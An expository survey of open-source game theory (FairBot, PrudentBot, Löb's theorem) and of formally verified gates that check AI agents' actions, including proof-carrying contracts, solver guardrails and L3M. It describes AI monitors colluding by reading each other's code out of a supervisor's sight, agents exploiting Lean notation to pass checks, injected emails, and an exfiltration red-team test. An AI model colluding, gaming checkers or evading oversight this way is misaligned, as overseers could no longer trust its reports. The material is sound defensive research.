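The simplest cooperative example is a program, now known as CliqueBot, that compares its opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 points each. A company that replaces its CliqueBot with anything else will face defection and earn at most 1 point, so neither company has a reason to switch. In the original game, an agent could defect and still receive the other's real data, but here a change to one program also changes what the other does.

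Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, because neither company gains by submitting a cooperative program against one that always defects.

CliqueBot is too fragile for practical use. If one company adds a comment to its copy or translates it into another programming language, the two programs defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems. Each system needs code specific to its fund's causes, so the two programs could never be identical. CliqueBot could include a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to identify every acceptable partner in advance.

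### Why two FairBots cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of program texts with a proof about behavior. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also express statements about programs if each program is represented by a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

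Two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This outcome is hard to predict because each FairBot seems to need a proof about the other, which depends on a proof about the first, and so on without end. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

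The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P for "the system proves P", and □P for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is then:

`if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P`

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. If it could prove statements of that form for every P, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

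The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give an outline of it, which can be filled in as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then P". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. If Ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this yields a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
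3. By the theorem's condition, □P → P. Combining this with step 2 gives □Ψ → P.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is just what Ψ means, so the system has now proved Ψ. Since Ψ is provable, step 3 yields P.

For two FairBots, possibly written in different languages, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
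2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Step 2 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of P. The system therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Neither program has to cooperate without proof that the other will. The argument depends only on the rule each program follows, so the programs can differ in their comments and programming languages. Both companies using FairBot is also a program equilibrium, because if one switches to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot will defect too.

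### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and earns 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

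The test with DefectBot needs a stronger set of axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search fails. If Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and the search would succeed. The argument therefore has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot adds this assumption as an axiom for the test. It then cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no opponent can exploit it.

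Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could in theory mutate and put its host in hospital. It almost never does, yet no one feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. The example is less convincing when the unconditional cooperator is an agent acting for a person, because that person bears the loss. Critch and colleagues suggest a more practical reason for the exploitation, that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population and so leave DefectBots with fewer victims.

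No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues show that even among programs that respond only to provable behavior, whenever two behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other.

### Searches that have to stop

FairBot as described is not a program that anyone could run, because a search through all possible proofs may never end. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. FairBot with such a limit is also known as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two DupocBots defect. To show that they cooperate when *k* is large, Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let P(*k*)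 be a statement about programs with limit *k*. Then:

`if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) P(k) → P(k), then ⊢ P(k) for all sufficiently large k`

The function *f*(*k*) has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, given a proof system in which checking a proof takes little computation. For two DupocBots, *f*(*k*) can simply be *k*, which easily meets this condition. The theorem guarantees that some limit is large enough but does not give its value.

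Critch's result extends to programs with different code and different limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within a length that grows with the size of the other's code. DupocBot cooperates only if there is a short proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it may defect against a company's cooperative program if the code is badly tangled.

CupodBot, an alternative that looks friendlier, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never defects against a cooperator. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. A limit of a billion characters is ample. Yet two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both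 programs find it. Löb's theorem leads these programs to take the action that requires a proof, whether or not that action is better for the players.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do when paired with each other, and around 95% predicted defection. The researchers argue that two organizations may be cooperating only because neither knows enough about the other to predict defection, so opening their records to each other could end that cooperation. They therefore advise institutions to adopt a policy like DupocBot's, of cooperating once they can tell that the other side will, before revealing how they work.

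### A computer-checked answer to an open question

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, though they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but this does not prove that they take opposite actions, because the exchange does not extend to the proof system they both use. A proof about cooperation could be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about defection, and a search with a limit might find only the shorter one.

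Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem by using a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that makes one symbol equal to 0 and the other equal to 1 without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so mirror-image programs always take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. In the data swap, DupocBot's owner would earn 3 points and CupodBot's owner nothing. The proof is for this system, and a system that treats the two actions differently would need its own argument.

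Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean. The formal version has about 159,000 lines, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them in about two months. To judge the results, a reader has to examine ten definitions and trust Lean and an existing library of logic.

The project also corrected a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. The exercise concerned a program that defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answered that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect, and a conditional whose first half is false counts as true in logic, so a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. Löb's theorem then implies that the sentence is provable, so the program defects. If specialists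 can get an exercise like this wrong, a company should not submit such a program based on intuition about what it will do.

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that another search of about the same length fails, which is an open question. The same question affects PrudentBot, because its test with DefectBot requires such a proof. When all searches have the same limit, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot if these proofs fit within the limit, and defects against both if they do not. Its cooperation is certain only when searches are unlimited.

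### Programs that run their opponents

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, but two programs that always do this would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple fix called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, such as 1%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and makes the same move.

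When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every level above it copies that choice. A company that submits DefectBot instead earns 3 points in 1% of games and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.02. That is well below the 2 points from cooperation, so the company has no reason to switch. The disadvantage of this method is that a defector occasionally exploits the program, which never happens to FairBot.

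Companies that choose their programs independently may end up with one that searches for proofs about its opponent and one that simulates its opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that two such programs, FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot, cooperate with each other if limits on proof length are ignored. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program does. The simulating program either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore lead both programs to cooperate, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

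PrudentBot is more demanding because it also tests how the other program plays against DefectBot. The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires it to defect with certainty in that test will not cooperate with it. The two cooperate if PrudentBot only requires it to defect with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε, or 99% in this example. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

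### When agents see only part of each other

Most agents will know something about each other without having the full code. They may know which company built the other agent, or have seen how it behaved in tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of probabilities instead of its opponent's code. The list gives the probability that the opponent is each of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Each program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their combined probability reaches a threshold that represents its caution.

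The signal's transparency is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. At 0, the programs learn nothing about each other, and at 1, they know exactly which program they face. In between, a program may confuse its opponent with others that have similar behavior or similar-looking code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

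| Caution (probability required) | Confusion by similar behavior | Confusion by similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above the average become more common. No population reached full cooperation below the threshold, but every population did at or above it, even though mutual defection was always an equilibrium too. This eases the worry that readable code makes cooperation possible but not likely.

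The experiment covers one small set of programs, and there is no general theorem that more transparency always helps. The single thresholds also depend on assuming that the disputed proofs about failed searches do not fit within the limit. On the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but more cautious programs also cooperate in separate ranges of low transparency. Only agents that demand certainty need full transparency. An agent willing to act on 80% confidence can manage with about half the information, though it gives up FairBot's guarantee and may cooperate with a defector.

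### Cooperation at other people's expense

The programs in these theorems do not refer to payoffs or to anyone outside the game. In the data swap, cooperation helps both companies and need not harm anyone. If the players are two sellers' pricing agents, "cooperate" may mean keeping prices high at customers' expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between pricing algorithms can be a problem. A proof that each agent will keep its price high if the other does would support a cartel, just as a proof of cooperation supports the data swap.

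Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that check each other's work. If each agent would gain by reporting the other but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that both stay silent. More transparency between the agents then makes the checks less reliable. The agents can collude just by reading each other's code, so a supervisor who monitors only their conversations would miss the collusion.

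Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control what agents can learn about each other. For example, a supervisor could read both programs while hiding each from the other. This is feasible inside one company, but on an open market it conflicts with a delegator's need to inspect the components it uses.

### How much the theory assumes

Barasz and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call several features of their setup artificial, especially the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Real agents may not satisfy four of the theory's assumptions, though there is a reasonable reply to each of these objections.

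Such proofs require readable code, but companies often keep their code secret, and a language model's weights do not reveal its decisions in a form that supports these proofs. The best reply is to have a small conventional program between the model and the outside world make the final decision, and to publish only that program. In the data swap, it would release the dataset once it had a proof that the other company's program would release its own. The proofs would then cover only a few lines of ordinary code, but they help only if the data cannot leave by another route.

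Programs might also cooperate without proofs. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players defined by adjustable numbers, as neural networks are. Each player's probability of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times the other player's number. Each player adjusts its number to increase its own score. Starting from the midpoint, where each cooperates half the time, the players move toward cooperation only if γ is above an exact threshold.

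In the data swap, a player that becomes slightly more cooperative loses 1 point for each unit of change, but it also makes the other player γ units more cooperative, and each of those units is worth 2 points. The player gains overall when 2γ is greater than 1, so the threshold for γ is ½. However, this model still gives each player full access to the other's numbers. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response at all, they did not reliably learn to cooperate. Experiments are needed to find out how real language models behave when they can read each other's code.

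Randomness is less of an obstacle. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. If their proof-search limits are large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%.

Two companies might use different axioms, so that one program cannot rely on the other's proof. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can still cooperate if both proof systems can prove everything that some common base system proves, Löb's argument works in the base system, and the base system can itself prove these facts. Two FairBots can cooperate even when their axioms contradict each other, with one assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other that it is not. The companies must still agree on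 what "cooperate" means. If the proof covers only the sending of a file with the right name and size, both programs can satisfy it by sending junk, and this specification gap recreates the original dilemma.

A program that searches for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues call such searches impractical, and they prove what their programs would do instead of running them. But the theorems do not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if each program tries the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both will finish in a fraction of a second. The companies could also attach the proof to their code, as Necula and Lee's code producers did, so that each program only had to check it. This works for simple programs designed to be easy to analyse. It does not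 help when a decision depends on showing that another search fails, since that proof may be longer than the limit allows.

The most serious objection concerns the assumption that the code shown is the code run, because without it the cooperative equilibria disappear. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes (when neither player randomizes its choice of program) are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if two programs cooperate, one player can replace its program with another that looks the same but defects. The opponent sees no difference and still cooperates, so the switch raises the first player's score from 2 to 3. Cooperation was therefore not an equilibrium, and only mutual defection is left.

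Testing does not solve this problem if a program can detect when it is being tested. Remote attestation is a better answer because it ties the published code to the running program. The companies could also have a machine that neither controls run both programs and carry out the exchange. With either method, each company has to trust the hardware or the machine's operator. Each also has to rule out a second program acting for the other company outside the exchange, because evidence that one program is running does not show that no others are.

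## Systems that require an agent to prove each action safe

Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code have to be simple enough to reason about, which rules out language models. A delegator can avoid this problem by checking the model's actions instead of proving anything about the model itself. The agent sends each proposed action to a gate, a conventional program that controls the tools and credentials, and the gate carries out only actions that come with a valid proof that they are safe. Ciliberto and colleagues developed this idea in the most detail, in a system they call proof-carrying contracts.

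A proof that a hotel booking keeps total spending within budget depends only on the booking tool and the amount already spent. It remains valid even if the supplier has updated the model, a malicious email has hijacked the agent, or the agent secretly works for the hotel. As long as the agent can act only through the gate that checks these proofs, the guarantee requires no other assumptions about the agent.

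### A contract for a three-night trip

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. Both sides sign a contract written in a formal language.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses, which must hold at every instant | Commitments of at most 2,000 EUR, including fees; passport sent only to the consulate; a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every booked hotel |
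| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights, and a granted visa |
| Escrow | 300 EUR for the agency, separate from the travel budget |
| Other endings | Refund of the escrow if the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days after signing |

The gate in this system is the Airlock, a sandbox that runs the agency's agent and holds the escrow and the passport. Its software is open, and both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version is running before they sign, so it does not matter who hosts it. The agent can interact with anything outside the Airlock only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and settle the contract. The agent never receives the passport's contents, so it cannot copy them into a message.

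When no formula can define a term, such as "a good hotel", the parties appoint an expert. Here the expert is a particular model with a particular prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews, and its verdict counts as true under the contract. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again about the same evidence, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better answer. This makes the clause precise, but the model may still rate a bad hotel highly. A hotel could write its description to please the model, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing a proposed expert on adversarial examples before signing.

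### What each call has to prove

The agent works much as it would without the Airlock, except that it attaches a proof to every tool call. The Airlock itself forms the statement to be proved, which is called the obligation. To do so it uses the contract, the agent's view of the current state, and a model of the tool, which is a description of everything that could happen during the call. Write C(s) for "state s satisfies every clause" and D(s, s′) for "a call that starts in state s may pass through state s′". The basic obligation is:

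`for every s that fits the agent's view and satisfies C: D(s, s′) for at least one s′, and C(s′) for every s′ with D(s, s′)`

The obligation covers every state that fits the agent's view because the agent may not see everything. It covers every outcome s′ because the agent does not control what the hotel or the payment provider does. It also requires at least one s′ to exist. Otherwise, "every outcome is safe" would be true for any input where the tool's model described no outcome, and the agent could make a call whose effects nobody had described.

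Suppose the agent has made no bookings yet. It tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 EUR. Later, it tries to book the Aurora for up to 900 EUR, after the expert rates it 8. In a simple model of the booking tool, a booking either has not gone through, so nothing has changed, or is on record with its full amount committed. The clauses still hold in the first case, so the proof only has to show that they hold in the second.

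| Clause, once the booking is on record | Belvedere, 260 EUR | Aurora, 900 EUR |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments of at most 2,000 EUR | Holds | Holds |
| Passport sent only to the consulate | Holds | Holds |
| Recorded rating of at least 7 | Fails, no rating | Holds, rating of 8 |
| Decision | Rejected | Accepted |

The Belvedere obligation is false, so no proof of it can pass the checker. The agent then asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. The Airlock has no information that the agency wanted a commission, and its check doesn't require any. Similarly, when a planted email instructs the agent to send the passport to an unknown address and the agent tries, the Airlock rejects the call because the address is not on the approved list.

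Payment also requires a proof. If the agent asks to settle the contract while the visa is pending, it cannot prove the goal, and the Airlock rejects the request. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock releases the 300 EUR. The family cannot then withhold the money, so the contract also protects the agency.

The state may change while the agent is writing its proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between calls that can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover any state those steps could produce. If more steps than that have passed, the request expires.

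Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the routine with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is $100, the jobs cost up to $2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The clause reserves $10 for the shutdown by requiring that the bill never exceed $90 before the shutdown begins. A $100 cap alone would be impossible to keep, because at $99 it would be too late to stop the jobs. If the routine checks the bill every ten minutes, the jobs can add $20 between checks, so it leaves them running only if the bill is at most $70 and otherwise stops them.

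### What the theorems guarantee

The commitment theorem states that all of a contract's clauses hold at every instant from its start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The clauses are an invariant, and the argument has the same form as the one for the $100 payment tool, except that the agent must submit a new proof for each call, showing that the call preserves the clauses.

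Under the completion theorem, a contract can end in at most one of three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting it did not hold. It is settled only if the goal held when settlement began. It is terminated only if the control routine found an agreed reason, such as a refused visa. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination must begin by then.

Neither theorem guarantees that the family gets its trip. An agent that does nothing for 30 days satisfies every clause, and the family gets its escrow back. An agent may also fail to find a proof in time, even for a safe action.

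The commitment theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- The tools' models include every state that a call or an outside event can produce.
- The control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and keeps them satisfied between calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified, which includes executing exactly the call that the proof was about.

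The last assumption is easy to violate. Lean lets users define new notation, so an agent that could change the notation might make the written obligation mean "true", which is trivial to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a Lean submission system in which agents exploited this weakness. To prevent this, they have the Airlock build the obligation directly in the checker's internal language, where notation has no effect.

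### When keeping the contract keeps the family safe

The clauses concern the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its bank account and its passport. Three further conditions connect the two.

Fidelity requires the records to remain a true description of the world. For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues use a ledger in which the Airlock reserves an amount before asking the provider to issue a payment instruction with a limit. For each instruction,

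`amount charged ≤ provider's limit ≤ amount reserved`

Adding these inequalities over all instructions shows that total charges cannot exceed total reservations, and the clause keeps total reservations within 2,000 EUR. This limit also covers charges that arrive after the contract closes, because the reservations already include them. But the first inequality depends on the provider. If the provider lets hotels charge 5% over the limit, the Airlock has to reserve 945 EUR for a 900 EUR booking.

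A valid signature on a booking confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else. The parties have to decide whether "booked" means that the service issued a confirmation or that the hotel is still holding the room. The second meaning requires a commitment from the hotel.

To be adequate, the clauses must imply the protection the parties want when the records are true. Checking this for the budget clause takes simple arithmetic. For other clauses, the parties may have trouble stating what protection they want.

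Isolation requires that the agent can affect the world only through its calls to the Airlock. A second set of payment credentials would defeat the ledger, as it would defeat Nandi and colleagues' payment journal. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that under isolation, an engineer can establish that the tools' models are complete and the records faithful by studying the tools with no agent running. The result then holds for every agent, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's character, but it rests on many assumptions about the agent's surroundings. The parties also have to settle who is responsible for each assumption.

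Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4, but they report no experiments. They propose measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time and what the whole system costs. Each proof in their sample session takes one line of Lean, but the session is illustrative and the scripts are schematic. The theorems cover only one agent under one contract. If the travel agency's agent hired a visa specialist, or two agents drew on the same budget, the family would need further theorems, which the researchers leave to a second paper.

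### Letting a solver decide

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action itself instead of asking the agent for a proof. The agent describes the action in a fixed format, and a translator turns the description into a logical formula. Z3, a widely used automated solver, then checks whether the action, the current state and a set of hand-written safety axioms can all be true together. If they can't, the system blocks the action. The agent may send its own proof code with the action, but the system doesn't trust that code.

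In the financial example, an agent may transfer at most 500 in total. Changing this limit requires privilege level 10, and the agent has level 1. If the agent has already sent 300, the solver rejects a further transfer of 250 because the total would be 550, which contradicts the axiom that sets the limit. Splitting the money into smaller transfers does not get around the limit, because the state includes the running total.

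Wu and colleagues used agents built on several language models to test attacks that split transfers or tried to raise the limit, along with legitimate transfers. Their system made no errors for any of the five models that produced usable runs. Access rules that checked each action in isolation were right only half the time for four of the five. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, excluding the rest of the system, and the judge took about 15 seconds.

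Wu and colleagues also gave an agent 12 rounds to get confidential data out of a simulated company network. One axiom barred any session that had read confidential data from switching to the public internet. The agent read the data but could not send it out, and eventually gave up. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed on small problems whose rules Wu and colleagues wrote themselves. They describe the tests as illustrations rather than a representative benchmark.

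The safety guarantee comes from a written induction argument. The argument assumes that the structured description matches what the action really does, and that the agent cannot alter the axioms or the recorded state. It also assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, because the solver checks only that an action is consistent with the axioms. For example, if an agent has sent 300 and proposes to send 190 more, the formula might leave open a fee of up to 20. A consistency check can set the fee to zero and approve the transfer, even though the total could reach 510 and break the rule. The obligation in a proof-carrying contract would fail here because it covers every possible fee. A designer could fix the solver's check by making it search for an outcome that breaks the rule and approve the action only if there is none.

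### Certificates for each layer

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) attaches Lean certificates to several stages of a language-model system. Separate types cover whether retrieved documents contradict an answer, how far rewording a query changes its numerical representation, and an agent's actions. Each certificate lists its assumptions in four tiers: Lean's own axioms, standard mathematics not yet formalised in a suitable form, cryptographic assumptions, and judgments by models or people. Better libraries could eventually remove the middle two tiers, but the last will remain because no proof can show that a model has correctly judged whether a passage contradicts a claim.

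To certify an agent's actions, a person writes, for each tool, a precondition that must hold before the call and a postcondition that must hold after it. For example, a file may be deleted only if it lies inside the working folder and belongs to the user. The model proposes a call, and a small program checks the precondition, runs the tool and checks the postcondition. If an action is irreversible, only the precondition can prevent the harm. A Lean theorem shows that every step in a certified sequence met its conditions, but not that the conditions were the right ones.

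Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the runs of an agent based on GPT-5 in a file-system sandbox. The certificate gate blocked 12 of them (67%), short of Koomullil's preset target of 95%, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions. Of the six unsafe actions that the gate let through, five were deletions that the conditions allowed because they were within a limit of five. The other moved a recently changed file, and the conditions for moving files did not cover a file's age. The gate enforced every condition it had, so all six failures came from the specification gap, either in the conditions or in the test's definition of an unsafe action.

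Koomullil had planned to test the gate with malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read, but more than 95% of the time GPT-5 refused to follow them. The results therefore come from testing the gate alone, on a small set of attacks written by hand.

### Proving the harness instead of the action

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) moves the proofs from the agent's actions to its harness, the software that turns a model's requests into real effects. L3M is written in Lean, and its theorems concern the checks that the harness performs, so the agent does not have to prove anything.

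When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of authority a person has granted it. A file token lists the directories the agent may write to, and a network token lists the hosts it may contact. Every operation that affects the outside world needs the matching token, and a tool written without one does not compile. One theorem shows that a file tool cannot name a path that leads outside the agent's directories. Another shows that the harness never creates a token for authority the agent was not granted. An agent can also write new tools in Lean, and the harness lets them use only the tokens the agent already has.

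Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has completely taken over the model. The model can then do anything within its grant, including a lot of damage. An agent with access to private source code and permission to contact any host can send the code to a stranger without violating any theorem. A proof-carrying contract could rule this out with a clause restricting who may receive the code.

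The theorems cover only individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues state that they have no theorem about a whole session, and they rely on argument and testing to support the claim that the checks combine into a safe system. The trusted base includes the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, programs such as Git, and the person who wrote the grant.

L3M has the most informative test of the four designs because it measures how much useful work a restricted agent can still do. Eisenach and colleagues chose 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a computer and grades the computer's final state. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 with three attempts per task. The "tame" configurations offered only tools whose effects could be undone by the harness or were limited by a token.

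| Configuration | Solved within three attempts | Tokens per successful attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.43 |
| L3M with a command shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 |
| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 7.74 |
| L3M, tame tools, no self-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 |

The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell reflects both L3M's security measures and its lack of performance tuning. A fairer comparison is between L3M with and without the shell, which have success rates of 41.7% and 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues interpret this as L3M keeping about two thirds of its performance without the shell. But the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, so by that count it kept only a little over half. With 37 tasks, both figures are rough.

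Instead of removing the shell, a system can have a second model review each shell command before it runs. The review had no clear effect on success, but each attempt used about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. Since a reviewer can be wrong, the review is an extra precaution outside the proven guarantee.

The four designs place the burden of proof differently.

| Design | What is proved | Who supplies the proof | What people must trust | Tests |
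|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying contracts | Each call keeps every clause, whatever its outcome | The agent, or a prover working for it | Checker, Airlock, tool models, isolation | None reported |
| Solver-checked actions | Each action is consistent with the axioms | Nobody; the solver decides | Solver, translation, axioms, recorded state | Two small simulations |
| Action certificates | Each step meets its pre- and postconditions | The checking program | Lean, the conditions, the tools | 18 unsafe actions in a sandbox |
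| L3M | The harness's checks limit what tools can reach | The harness's developers, in advance | Lean, operating system, the person's grant | 37 benchmark tasks, without attacks |

None of these tests was a field trial with real customers, money or attackers. They also measured different things, so the results do not show which design is best.

### Policy engines and smart contracts

A policy engine is a program that allows or blocks each action according to fixed rules, and many companies already use one to control access to their systems. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that such rules are often stricter than necessary. For the travel contract, a rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 EUR would keep the total within 2,000 EUR. But it would reject a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, which total only 1,900 EUR. The Airlock would accept all three bookings.

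This example is a little unfair to policy engines. A rule that adds each booking to a running total and compares the result with 2,000 EUR is as permissive as the Airlock and needs no proofs from the agent. Wu and colleagues' solver applies a rule like this. For budgets, approved recipients and minimum ratings, a good policy engine is probably the simpler choice.

Proofs are useful when no program can decide the rule in every case. Suppose a contract lets an agent run its own code on a company's server, but only code that is certain to finish. No policy engine can correctly identify all such programs, so a safe one has to reject some code that would finish. An agent can still prove that its particular program finishes, and the gate only has to check the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues show that no gate working from the same information can safely allow a call whose obligation, the statement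 the agent must prove, is false. Requiring the obligation to be true is therefore the most permissive safe rule, relative to the tools' models. However, the gate still blocks a call with a true obligation if the agent cannot find a proof.

Proofs may also save work for whoever writes the rules. A policy writer has to show that every action the policy permits is safe in every situation. With a proof-carrying contract, the writer states what must remain true and models the tools, and the agent has to justify only the actions it wants to take.

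A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. It resembles the escrow in the travel contract, but it directly controls only what happens on the blockchain. The Airlock also controls emails, documents and bookings, and could use a blockchain to make its payments. Neither can observe the world directly, so both need an outside source to report, for example, that the consulate has granted a visa.

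### The difficulty of writing the contract

The specification gap affects every design here. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Wu and colleagues concede that their system proves only that the axioms people thought to include are not violated, and they consider it better suited to a short list of firm prohibitions than to broad commercial terms.

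The travel contract also has gaps. Its formulas allow the agent to book three hotels in three different cities, and to book all three nights before the consulate decides on the visa. If the consulate then refuses, the Airlock returns the 300 EUR escrow. But the family may still owe up to 2,000 EUR for rooms it cannot use, even though no clause has been broken and the theorems still hold.

Ciliberto and colleagues answer the objection mainly with reuse. A capability module packages a tool with its model, its proofs and the conditions it needs from outside services. A payment module's developer proves once that the module reserves money before issuing instructions, and contracts with different budgets can all rely on that proof. Another theorem shows that modules keep their guarantees when a contract combines them, provided that no module causes changes that another module's proof ruled out.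 Reviewed templates could make common clauses reusable too, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients.

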